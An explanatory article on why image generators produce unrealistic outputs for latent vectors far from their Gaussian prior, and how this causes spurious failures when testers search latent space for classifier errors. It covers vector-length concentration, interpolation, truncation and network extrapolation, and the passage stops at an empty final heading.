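# Why generative models fail at the edges of their input distribution, and what this does to adversarial search

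## Generators, their inputs, and searching through them for failures

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs or handwritten digits, to produce new examples of the same kind. Most models that produce images start from a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, which a network called the generator turns into an image. The designers fix the distribution of these numbers, called the prior, in advance. It is usually a standard Gaussian, in which each number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

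Users of a trained generator don't have to sample its inputs from the prior, because it returns an image for any vector of the right length. Software testers therefore search through latent vectors for images that another network, such as a classifier, gets wrong. But generators also produce broken images, so the search may find the generator's faults instead of the classifier's. Whether this happens depends partly on how the generator learned to map vectors to images.

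### How a random vector becomes an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of a generator G and a discriminator D. Suppose the training data come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small gray images of handwritten digits. Each round of training begins with a batch of latent vectors z, drawn from the prior, and the images G(z) that the generator computes from them. The discriminator receives these images along with a batch of real digits and gives each one a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. An update to D then raises the scores of real digits and lowers those of generated ones. For the second half of the round the procedure draws fresh vectors from the prior and updates G so that its images score higher. Goodfellow and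 colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, the two networks play the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where the first term is an average over real images x and the second an average over latent vectors z from the prior. Given unlimited capacity, the game has one solution: generated images follow exactly the distribution of the real ones, and D can do no better than output 1/2 for everything. That guarantee concerns the whole stream of images that the prior gives rise to, and it does not extend to each single vector. Two generators that differ only on vectors the prior almost never produces get practically the same value in this game.

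A plain GAN trained on handwritten digits doesn't let the user choose which digit it generates. Mehdi Mirza and Simon Osindero added this control in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) by giving both the generator and the discriminator a label, such as "9", along with their usual inputs. The latent vector then determines what the label doesn't specify, such as the digit's slant or stroke thickness.

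The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling proposed in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), arrives at a similar mapping by another route. An encoder turns each real image x into a small Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over latent vectors. A decoder, which serves as the generator, rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the quantity that training maximizes as

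$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior p(z). To make a new digit, a user samples a vector from the prior and passes it directly to the decoder. But the decoder was trained on vectors from the encoder, which resemble samples from the prior only as closely as the penalty has made them.

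A diffusion model trains on real images with Gaussian noise added, in amounts from faint to overwhelming, and learns to predict the noise. At the highest noise level, almost nothing of the image remains. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The original sampler also injects fresh noise during this process, so one starting point can lead to many different images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) sets the injected noise to zero, which requires no retraining. The starting noise then determines the image and can serve as a latent vector. Flow matching, a related technique, has the same property. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) describes its sampling procedure as a deterministic map, which a user can also run backward from an image to its noise.

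### Why testers search latent vectors and not pixels

The target model is the network whose failures a tester wants to find. The running example is a classifier that assigns one of the ten digits to any 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image. The tester looks for images that the classifier gets wrong by running an adversarial search, which is an optimization over inputs.

The older method starts from a real digit with a known label and alters its pixels slightly. A small enough change cannot turn a 5 into a 3, so the label still applies, and any change in the classifier's answer counts as a mistake. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, object that the results look like digits under random noise, which a classifier is unlikely to meet in ordinary use and which give a developer little idea of why the answer changed. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test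 Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, add that small pixel changes only produce images close to the originals and leave many other legitimate inputs untested. Larger pixel changes do not help much, because with 256 levels of gray there are 256 to the power 784 possible images of this size, and almost all of them are random noise.

A generator trained to turn vectors into digits seems useful for finding a digit classifier's failures. Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST together with an inverter, a network that estimates the latent vector behind a given image. They then sampled vectors from a widening range around that point until the classifier's answer changed. With LeNet, an early digit classifier, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 was enough to change the answer to "3". A person could have made that change with a pen, and it hints at what the classifier depends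 on.

Another reason to search latent vectors is that they can contain fewer numbers than the image, though this isn't true of every generator. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built digit generators of all three kinds. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while the GAN's latent vector had 100 numbers and the VAE's had 400. The diffusion model's had 16,384, about twenty times the number of pixels. The remaining reason to search a space that large is the hope that nearly every point in it corresponds to a sensible picture. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that searching a latent space typically gives more images that resemble the training data than altering pixels does.

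*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) uses this approach to search for whole regions of failures, whereas most earlier methods looked for one failure at a time. It applies the method to classifiers of digits and photographs, and presents it as automated red-teaming, meaning a deliberate attack on a system to expose its weaknesses.

When a search changes a generator's inputs instead of the pixels of an existing image, each new image has no labelled original close by, so its true label has to be assumed. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) searched a conditional GAN for digits and faces that a classifier got wrong, and they had to pay crowd workers to say what each image showed.

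### Which failures count

Ordinary software often rejects bad input. In an example from Riccio and Tonella, a square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number. An image classifier, however, accepts any array of the right shape, and one built for animals will label a picture of a car as an animal. The tester therefore has to decide whether a wrong answer matters.

Suppose the tester gives the generator the label 9, and the search returns three images, none of which the classifier labels 9. The first is clearly a 9, but the classifier labels it 4. This is the kind of mistake the tester was looking for.

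In the second image, the loop at the top has opened, so the digit is now a real 4. The classifier correctly labels it "4", but the test program records a failure because the expected label is 9.

The third is a scribble. The classifier has only ten possible answers, all of them wrong here, and it gives one of them, say 7.

An image is valid if people recognize it as belonging to the task's domain, so the scribble is invalid. Riccio and Tonella define validity by whether a person can confidently give the image one of the task's labels. Label preservation further requires that a valid image still show the class it was meant to show. The open-topped figure is valid but doesn't preserve its label. A spurious failure is an apparent failure of the target model that comes from an invalid or mislabelled output of the generator, so the second and third images are spurious failures and only the first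 is genuine.

Invalid images and images that no longer show the intended digit are common enough to change a tester's conclusions. Maryam and colleagues ran their GAN search from 99 digits that the classifier had labelled correctly, using the larger of two step sizes, and 96 of the searches ended in an apparent failure. Two people then examined each of the 96 images. They agreed that 67 were valid, but only 42 of those still showed the intended digit, so fewer than half of the apparent failures were confirmed. The other 25 valid images had turned into a different digit. The assessors either judged the remaining 29 images invalid or disagreed about them.

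An invalid image does not always cause a failure. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) shows a generated digit that people rejected as invalid but to which the classifier gave the expected label. A tester who inspects only the failures would miss that image, and it would count as a pass for the classifier.

### The argument in four steps

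The worry about searching through generators can be set out as the following argument, reconstructed from assumptions and precautions in the testing literature. It does not appear in this form in any of the works above.

1. Training fitted the generator only on latent vectors drawn from the prior.
2. On vectors that the prior produces rarely or never, the generator's images are often unrealistic.
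3. A search for failures of the target model moves toward such vectors.
4. A failure on an unrealistic image is weak evidence about how the target model handles real ones.

If all four hold, an unconstrained search overcounts the target model's weaknesses and can lead a developer to fix how the model handles scribbles that no user will submit.

Step 1 is literally true of GANs, whose training draws new vectors from the prior at every update. It is approximately true of VAEs, for the reason given above. It needs qualification for diffusion models, because the network trains on real images with noise added at every level, and only the noisiest of these resemble draws from the prior.

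Step 2 does not follow from step 1. A network may behave sensibly some way beyond its training inputs, and experiments are needed to find out how far. Song, Shu and colleagues started from the opposite idealization, in which the legitimate images are exactly the images a perfect generator produces from every label and every latent vector, however unlikely. They treated real generators as approximations to this ideal. Their search penalized moving far from a random draw, but they said they did this to make the results more varied.

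Step 3 depends on what the search optimizes. Maryam and colleagues minimized the classifier's confidence in the expected digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and counted a negative value as a failure. That score ignores whether the image looks like a digit, so the search can drift toward bad images. It doesn't have to, because it stops at the first failure, which may be close to the start. They also kept each number in the latent vector within the range observed in training to prevent unrealistic images, a precaution that is useful only if steps 2 and 3 hold to some degree.

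Step 4 requires a judgment about what the test is for. Maryam and colleagues argue that images which cannot occur in the real world give no meaningful insight into a classifier's defects. That is persuasive for a classifier that reads ordinary handwriting, but less so when an attacker chooses the input. An image can also be unrealistic without being invalid. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered photograph of a dog can look thoroughly artificial and still be recognizable as an animal. A classifier that fails on that photograph has arguably made a mistake, which is hard to say of one that fails on a scribble.

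The argument does not cover spurious failures that are realistic images of the wrong class, such as the 9 that has become a 4, because steps 2 and 4 do not apply to them. Riccio and Tonella found these to be the main problem on MNIST. They tested two tools that use a generative model. People judged 99 to 100 percent of the tools' images valid, but only 54 to 58 percent of the valid images kept their label, compared with 99 percent for DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels. Nearly all the generative tools' spurious failures were recognizable digits of the wrong class, so restricting the search to realistic images would not have excluded them.

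## What counts as the edge of the input distribution

Step 2 of the argument concerns latent vectors that the prior produces rarely or never. Because a continuous prior gives every exact vector a probability of zero, a definition of the edge has to name some other property that makes a vector unusual. Researchers use four: low density under the prior, unusually large or small length, a coordinate outside the range observed in training, and a pattern that independent random numbers almost never form.

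In two or three dimensions, a vector with one of these properties usually has the others. With hundreds of coordinates, a vector can be extreme by one definition and ordinary by another. The examples below use a standard Gaussian prior over 512 coordinates, which is the size of the latent vector in StyleGAN, a widely used family of image generators from NVIDIA.

### Why nearly all draws have the same length

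The squared length of a latent vector z is the sum of its squared coordinates. Under the standard Gaussian, each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2. The coordinates are independent, so means and variances both add up over the d coordinates:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = d, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\|z\|^2 = 2d$$

For d = 512 the squared length is therefore about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. To pass from squared length to length, note that near d a small change Δ in the squared length changes the length by about Δ/(2√d). The standard deviation of the length is then

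$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{2\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

As the dimension grows, the standard deviation of a Gaussian noise vector's length approaches 0.71. In 512 dimensions, a typical draw has length √512, or 22.6, and about 95 percent of draws have lengths between 21.2 and 24.0. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, derive the same limit from the exact distribution of the length. They search the starting noise of video-generating diffusion models for events such as spills and collisions. One of their models takes about a million numbers as noise, so its typical noise vector is about 1,000 long, but the standard deviation of the length is still 0.71.

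The Gaussian density, however, is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin, the vector of 512 zeros, where it is about 10¹¹¹ times the density at an ordinary draw. Yet the prior will never in practice produce a vector near the origin. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) explains that a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, and there is very little volume near the origin. Halving the radius from 22.6 raises the density by a factor of about 10⁸³ but shrinks the volume of a thin shell by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁴. The two effects balance at a radius of √(d − 1), which for 512 dimensions is again 22.6.

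### Where the four definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to the same six vectors. It compares densities with that of a draw of typical length.

| Vector of 512 numbers | Density | Length | Every coordinate within ±3? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | typical | 22.6 | one time in four | independent noise |
| Origin | 10¹¹¹ times higher | 0 | yes | constant |
| Midpoint of two independent draws | 10⁵⁶ times higher | 16 | almost always | independent noise, too faint |
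| Uniform draw from the box [−3, 3] | 10²²² times lower | 39 | yes | independent, but spread evenly instead of bell-shaped |
| All ones | typical | 22.6 | yes | constant |
| Ordinary draw with one coordinate set to 6 | typical | 23.4 | no | noise with one outlier |

Low density identifies vectors that are too long, such as the draw from the box, but not vectors that are too short. A test for the edge based on low density would accept the origin and would rank the midpoint of two draws above the draws themselves.

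The coordinate-range rule, which Maryam and colleagues used, keeps each latent coordinate within the range observed in training. Suppose that range is −3 to 3. A coordinate spread evenly over it has variance 3, so a vector of 512 such coordinates has length √1536, or 39, which is 23 standard deviations above the average for the Gaussian prior. The rule also excludes three quarters of genuine draws, because at least one of their 512 coordinates usually falls outside the range. Widening the range admits more genuine draws, but also even longer vectors. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which steers diffusion models toward images that a scoring network rates highly, calls such a rule "far too weak" for this reason. The rule does catch a vector of ordinary length with a single coordinate of 6, which the prior produces about once in a million draws.

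The all-ones vector has the density, length and range expected of Gaussian noise, but it is clearly not noise. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (Li, 2021) tests how such departures from noise affect Glow, an image generator built from invertible steps, using three latent inputs of the same length. The first had skewed values, the second had too many extreme values, and the third had a visible spatial pattern. All three produced poor images. Reshaping their values toward independent Gaussian noise, without changing the length, produced realistic ones.

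Information theory has a formal notion of a typical set, and one might hope that it settles the matter. It contains the vectors whose average information per coordinate is close to the entropy h of a single coordinate:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{d}\log p(z) - h \right| \le \delta$$

For the standard Gaussian, h is ½ log(2πe), and after substituting the density the left side reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left| \frac{\|z\|^2}{d} - 1 \right|$$

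The formal typical set is a shell of vectors with length near √d. It contains the all-ones vector, whose length is exactly √d, however small the tolerance δ is. Li warns that checking a vector's length does not show that it came from the typical set, but the formal definition Li quotes depends only on length. Seo and colleagues describe a stricter and more useful notion, in which a typical sample has many different statistics close to their expected values. A typical vector in this sense has a length near √d and also looks like independent noise.

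### Straight lines and arcs between two vectors

The gap between density and length affects interpolation, in which a user generates images from points along a path between two latent vectors, usually to watch one image turn into another. The obvious path is a straight line. At its midpoint, each coordinate is the average of two independent Gaussian numbers and has variance ½, so the length is √256, or 16. This is 6.6, or about nine standard deviations, below the typical length. The chance that a single draw is this short is less than one in 10²¹.

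White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, described this effect for 100 dimensions, where the length sags from about 10 at the ends to about 7 in the middle. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, worked out how it grows with the dimension. They compared the squared lengths of training vectors with those of midpoints, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and obtained

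$$\frac{d}{2}(1 - \ln 2)$$

This is about 15 in 100 dimensions and 79 in 512. Other averages have the same problem. The mean of n independent draws in d dimensions has length √(d/n), so averaging four draws in 512 dimensions gives a vector of length about 11.

White's remedy is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which computer animators had used for rotations. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the point a fraction t of the way along is

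$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z_1$$

If both endpoints have the same length, so does every point on the path. At the midpoint, the formula divides the straight-line average by cos(θ/2). Two independent draws in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically within a few degrees, so the divisor is about 0.71, which brings the length from 16 back up to 22.6. In White's examples, this removed the weak images found in the middle of the straight path.

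Kilcher and colleagues object that arcs can be needlessly long, become unstable when the ends are nearly opposite, and pass through images unrelated to either end. Their demonstration used opposite points, but the arc between independent draws is about a quarter circle and only 11 percent longer than the straight line, so the first two objections are much weaker there. The third may still hold, since a path of ordinary vectors can pass through any images the generator makes. Correct length makes the intermediate vectors plausible as inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting images are a sensible blend of the two ends.

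Slerp keeps the Gaussian distribution only approximately, though *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that the error vanishes as the dimension grows. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, confirm that dividing the straight-line point by √((1−t)² + t²) gives an exactly Gaussian result at every t, provided the two ends are independent draws. Without independence, the rule can give points of the wrong length. Interpolating from a vector to itself, for example, stretches the midpoint to a length of 32. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) offers a method that also covers other latent distributions and weighted sums of several vectors, for which slerp has no natural extension.

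### How the edge depends on the model

Some generators use a prior that is uniform between −1 and 1 in each coordinate. Leśniak and colleagues show that its draws also have nearly constant length, about √(d/3), which is 13 for 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The density is the same everywhere inside this cube and zero outside, so it can't be used to tell typical vectors from unusual ones within the cube. The all-ones vector, for example, is a corner of the cube and has the same density as any point inside, but its length of 22.6 is far greater than that of any vector the prior will produce in practice.

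Under this uniform prior, the coordinate range is a real boundary because no training vector has a coordinate beyond ±1, but slerp can cross it. The midpoint of an arc between two independent draws has about the length of a typical draw, but on average about 44 of its 512 coordinates lie outside the range. Slerp still improved the images in White's published examples, which come from a generator with a uniform prior, so the benefit of restoring the length evidently outweighed the harm of leaving the range in that case.

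A truncated normal distribution also has a hard cut-off. *Diamond in the rough* (Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues, 2021) describes how users of the image generator BigGAN redraw every latent number that exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, a 512-dimensional latent vector would have a length of only about 12, roughly 15 standard deviations below the average for the full Gaussian. Yet lower thresholds make BigGAN's images more realistic, though less varied. Li likewise shortened Glow's latent inputs to 0.7 times the usual length because Glow works best at that length. A latent vector can therefore be far too short to be a plausible draw from the full Gaussian and still produce a good image.

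Designers can also move the edge by changing the prior. Kilcher and colleagues kept all directions equally likely but drew the squared length from a gamma distribution that places much more probability near the origin. Short vectors then became common in training, and the mismatch at midpoints stopped growing with the dimension. Some mismatch remained, and Leśniak and colleagues prove that no prior with a finite mean can remove it entirely, unless the prior always returns the same vector. If midpoints had the same distribution as single draws, so would averages of four, eight or sixteen draws. Those averages converge to the mean as the number of draws grows, so every single draw would have to equal the mean.

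This proof does not apply to the Cauchy distribution because that distribution has no mean. Its tails are so heavy that ordinary sampling regularly produces a few enormous vectors. Leśniak and colleagues trained a generator with a Cauchy prior and found that linear interpolation worked, but some samples from the prior itself produced failed images.

Other models fix the length. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) trains a flow-matching model on noise vectors that all have the same length. If that length were exactly 22.6, a vector of length 23.5 would fall outside the training distribution, even though that length is ordinary for Gaussian noise. Progressive GAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN, accepts a vector of any length but rescales it to a fixed length before use. Wen and colleagues point out that, for such a network, restricting the search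 to vectors of the right length cannot separate good inputs from bad ones.

StyleGAN applies the same rescaling to z, so only the direction of z affects the image. Multiplying z by ten changes nothing, and StyleGAN rescales the midpoint of two draws from length 16 to 22.6, like any other vector. A separate mapping network then turns the rescaled vector into w, another list of 512 numbers, which controls the layers that produce the image. The space of these lists is called W.

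Many users of StyleGAN edit w directly because this gives them finer control, so the edge that matters for them is in W. The mapping network sends the sphere of rescaled inputs to a curved region of W, and the layers that draw the image were trained only on vectors from that region. No simple formula describes the region's shape, so users have to estimate from samples which vectors are ordinary. Li enlarged the search space by using 14 style vectors, assigned to different layers, after finding that a single 512-number vector was generally not enough to reproduce a real image. Each of the 14 may be ordinary even if training rarely or never produced the combination.

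The architecture also affects whether a pattern such as the all-ones vector matters. A Gaussian prior has no preferred direction, so it is as likely to produce a vector close to all ones as one close to any other chosen point on the sphere. If a generator's first layer combines all coordinates through learned weights, the architecture doesn't single out the all-ones direction either, because rotating the latent space and adjusting those weights to match leaves every image unchanged. Glow and diffusion models, by contrast, arrange their latent numbers in a grid and process neighbours together, so they process a stripe in the noise as a spatial pattern.

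For a VAE, the prior may be the wrong reference, because the decoder learned from the encoder's vectors. White describes "dead zones", regions that the prior covers but that the model never learned to use. A vector in one of these regions can match the Gaussian prior on every measure and still be unlike the vectors the decoder was trained on.

### What a test for typical vectors can establish

If genuine draws fall within a test's interval 99.99 percent of the time, a vector far outside it almost certainly did not come from the prior. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a vector did come from the prior. For example, sorting the 512 numbers of an ordinary draw from smallest to largest leaves the length, density, range and histogram unchanged, but turns the vector into a smooth ramp that the prior would almost never produce.

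Hwang and colleagues say the typical set is hard to describe exactly, so they approximate it with a series of increasingly strict checks. For a noise vector of 65,536 numbers, a 99.99 percent interval for a single coordinate runs from −3.89 to 3.89. They then sort the values and give each rank its own interval, which is only 0.038 wide near the middle rank. This fixes the histogram almost completely, but stripes remain visible in the noise because sorting discards all information about position. Their next check divides the vector into small blocks and requires each block to contain a suitable mix of low and high values. Further checks cover the mean and spread of each block, and they repeat the whole procedure after several mathematical transformations.

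Seo and colleagues use three statistics, the first of which is the length of the noise vector. For the second, they shuffle the coordinates, cut them into blocks and check that positions within a block are uncorrelated. The sorted ramp passes this check as easily as a genuine draw because shuffling destroys its order. It fails the third, which measures whether the noise has equal energy at all spatial frequencies, because nearly all of a ramp's energy is at the lowest ones.

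Other patterns pass all three checks, such as an ordinary draw of 256 numbers written out twice in a row. The vector's length is usually acceptable, and shuffling hides most of the repetition. Its energy sits in every second frequency at double strength, which averages out to the expected level across any reasonably wide band. A tester could add a check for repeated halves, but would then need another for a second half that copies the first with every sign reversed. Any finite list of statistics leaves some regularities unchecked, so passing shows only that a vector resembles ordinary draws in the ways those statistics measure.

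## Why outputs get worse where training was thin

A latent vector that is unusual under the prior can still give a good image, but steps 1 and 2 of the argument suggest that it often won't, because training did little to shape the generator's output for such vectors and nothing else makes that output realistic. Experiments support this for long vectors in some GANs and for several kinds of irregular noise in diffusion models. The results for short vectors conflict, and one GAN produced recognizable faces from latent regions that were never used in its training.

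### How little training reaches rare vectors

Training minimizes an average loss over draws from the prior, and each update follows the gradient of that average. Let R be a region of latent space, p its probability under the prior, and ℓ(z) the generator's loss on a single vector. The gradient splits into

$$\nabla L = p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(z) \mid z \in R] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(z) \mid z \notin R]$$

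If individual gradients are about equally large inside and outside R, the region contributes a share p of the average update.

A random input vector with 512 coordinates has about a four in a trillion chance of being longer than 27.6, which is 5 more than the typical length. A training run with 100 million draws therefore has roughly a one in 2,300 chance of including such a vector. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN in batches of 2,048 for about 165,000 iterations, or some 340 million vectors. Even that many draws in 512 dimensions would raise the chance to only about one in 700. A vector that never comes up in training produces no gradient, even if its image is broken and might have produced an unusually large one.

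A vector's absence from the training draws cannot fully explain why outputs get worse, because in 512 dimensions even an ordinary vector is far from all of them. The nearest of 100 million training draws to a fresh draw is typically about 27 away, and its direction differs by more than 70 degrees. The origin is only about 22.6 away from nearly every training vector. Generators still turn fresh draws into good images because the same weights process every vector, so an update made for one changes the output for others. Whether this also helps with unusually long or short vectors depends on how the network extrapolates.

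### What a network computes beyond its training data

Many generators are built largely from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, in *Polarity Sampling*, describe such a generator as a patchwork of simple maps. It divides latent space into regions, and within each region ω the output is

$$G(z) = A_\omega z + b_\omega$$

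for a fixed matrix and a fixed offset. There are finitely many regions, so a straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each output number changes at a constant rate.

This could happen so far out that it hardly matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it happens almost immediately. They proved that for a two-layer ReLU network f and any direction v,

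$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where β is a constant slope for that direction and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes training with squared loss and an idealized network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

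The slope need not match the function the network was supposed to learn. Xu and colleagues' networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but did well on linear functions if the training data covered every direction. Networks with tanh units instead could extrapolate a tanh function but not the others. Success depended on the architecture matching the task, and there is no reason to expect linear extrapolation to suit pictures of faces.

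The theorem does not cover GAN generators, which are deeper and are trained with a discriminator instead of squared loss. But a similar effect explains a fault that Leśniak and colleagues found in DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN that they trained on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Latent vectors much longer than those used in training produced unrealistic faces with heavily saturated colours. DCGAN's last step is a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 to give a colour intensity. In a ReLU network without offsets, tripling the latent vector triples the input to this function. An input of 0.5 becomes 1.5, for example, which raises the intensity from 0.46 to 0.91. Most of the image moves toward the extremes in this way, and intermediate shades disappear.

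*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often converge to a constant instead of growing in a straight line. This constant is close to the best guess a network could make without any input. A generator that behaved this way would return nearly the same image for every distant vector, and that image might be recognizable. StyleGAN rescales z to a fixed length, so the distance of z from the origin has no effect on the image.

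### What truncation shows about BigGAN

The best-known evidence that some latent vectors give better images than others comes from truncation, which pulls vectors toward the centre of their distribution. Humayun and colleagues trace it to a face generator that trained on numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its developers then sampled only between −0.5 and 0.5, which removed visible artifacts. BigGAN's redrawing of large latent numbers, which Brock and colleagues called the truncation trick, adapts the idea to Gaussian priors. With a threshold τ, each coordinate follows

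$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1) \quad \text{conditional on} \quad |z_i| \le \tau$$

Two common scores measure the effect. The Inception Score, for which higher is better, rises when a classifier labels the images confidently, but it does not fall when images within a class lack variety. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and both poor quality and missing variety raise it. The table gives BigGAN's results at 128 by 128 pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

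| Threshold | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 98.8 |
| Chosen for the best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 |
| Chosen to match the Inception Score of real validation images | 9.6 | 166.3 |
| Chosen for the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

Mild truncation improved both the Inception Score and the FID. Stronger truncation kept raising the Inception Score, eventually well above that of real photographs, but the loss of variety tripled the FID.

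Truncation at a threshold of 2 fits the explanation that rare vectors give bad images and truncation works by removing them, but truncation at 0.5 does not. At this resolution BigGAN's latent vector has 120 numbers and a typical length of 11.0. A threshold of 2 reduces the length to about 9.6, which is less than two standard deviations below average, so the truncated vectors are still within the prior's normal range. A threshold of 0.5 reduces it to about 3.1, some 11 standard deviations below average. Each coordinate then has a value that was common in training, but the prior would practically never produce the vector as a whole. Strong truncation therefore extrapolates toward the centre, and its success on some models counts against step 2. Neither threshold tests vectors that are too long.

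Many of Brock and colleagues' models could not extrapolate in this way. Some of the larger ones produced saturation artifacts when given truncated vectors. The remedy was orthogonal regularization, a penalty on each weight matrix W during training:

$$R_\beta(W) = \beta \,\| W^\top W \odot (\mathbf{1} - I) \|_F^2$$

Multiplying the layer's weight matrix W by itself gives the overlap between every pair of filters. Multiplying the result by 1 − I removes each filter's overlap with itself, so the penalty reduces overlap between different filters without limiting their size. With β set to 0.0001, 60 percent of models tolerated truncation, which shortens the input vectors, compared with 16 percent without the penalty. Both groups were trained on the same Gaussian prior, so whether short vectors worked depended heavily on properties of the network other than how often such vectors appeared in training.

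A further experiment by Brock and colleagues tested the thin-training explanation more directly. They varied the spread of the latent numbers from one training vector to the next, hoping that training on vectors of different lengths would make the generator more robust to truncation. They saw no apparent effect on performance, but did not explore the idea in depth.

Moving toward the centre also did not always help on JFT-300M, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs. The Inception Score usually peaked at truncation values between 0.5 and 1, not near zero as on ImageNet. Truncation raised a baseline model's score only from 23.3 to 23.9 at best. For a model of the same width with orthogonal regularization and two other changes, it raised the score from 24.8 to 35.8.

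### Hub vectors and large edits in StyleGAN

StyleGAN users truncate the style vector w instead of z. They calculate the mean of many style vectors and move each new one part of the way toward it:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Truncation moves latent vectors toward their mean by an amount set by ψ, where 1 leaves them unchanged and 0 always gives the mean. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling*, argue that truncation works because it approximates selecting better-trained vectors. They draw 10,000 latent vectors and list the five nearest neighbours of each. Most vectors appear on only a few lists, but some, called hubs, appear on 50 or more. They conjecture that hubs give better images because they lie where the sampling density is high and so were improved more by training.

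The next table compares hubs with truncation in StyleGAN2. Precision measures how many generated images fall among the real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the generator covers.

| Choice of style vectors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Truncation, ψ = 0.7 | 0.811 | 0.223 |
| Truncation, ψ = 0.3 | 0.892 | 0.015 |
| Hubs | 0.890 | 0.324 |

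Hubs matched the precision of strong truncation and kept most of the variety. Vectors that appeared on at most one list gave mostly poor images. The average distance from the mean was 6.2 for hubs, 6.9 for vectors truncated with ψ = 0.7, and 9.8 for random vectors. Hubs are unaltered draws from the prior, so comparing them with other unaltered draws stays within the prior.

The correlation does not show that training density is the cause. Density could be the cause in W, because the mapping network makes some parts of W denser than others. But the dense parts may also correspond to the most common kinds of photograph, which would have given the generator more real examples to learn from. The explanation fails in Z, the space of the original latent vectors. A Gaussian prior is the same in every direction and StyleGAN discards the length of z, so hubs chosen in Z point in every direction equally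 often and should give the same mix of images as random draws. Liang and colleagues present example images in which hubs from Z look better, but they give no scores for them.

Humayun and colleagues found that truncation had a negligible effect on Progressive GAN's precision and recall. This is expected because the model rescales its latent vectors, which undoes most of the truncation.

Editing can take a style vector, w, outside the region that the mapping network produces, and images can lose realism when someone searching for a particular picture makes large changes to w. Harada, Aihara and Sakai (2023), in *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images*, limit each edit according to how far w moves in each direction when z changes slightly. They then convert the edit into a change of z and recalculate w, so the result is always something the mapping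 network can produce. In tests of 500 successive moves from each of 1,000 random starting points, images remained photorealistic under large and repeated edits. This supports the idea that leaving the trained region causes the loss of realism. However, the limit also shortens each move, so a fair comparison has to account for the distance travelled.

Unusual images can still be good. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) steers existing GANs toward images with features rare among real photographs. In one example, a face gained curlier blonde hair and turned away from the camera. The method also found images of sufficient quality outside the region its rarity measure could score. Rarity here is a property of the image, not of the latent vector, but the result shows that a search can find uncommon images without making the generator fail.

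### Recognizable faces from untrained regions

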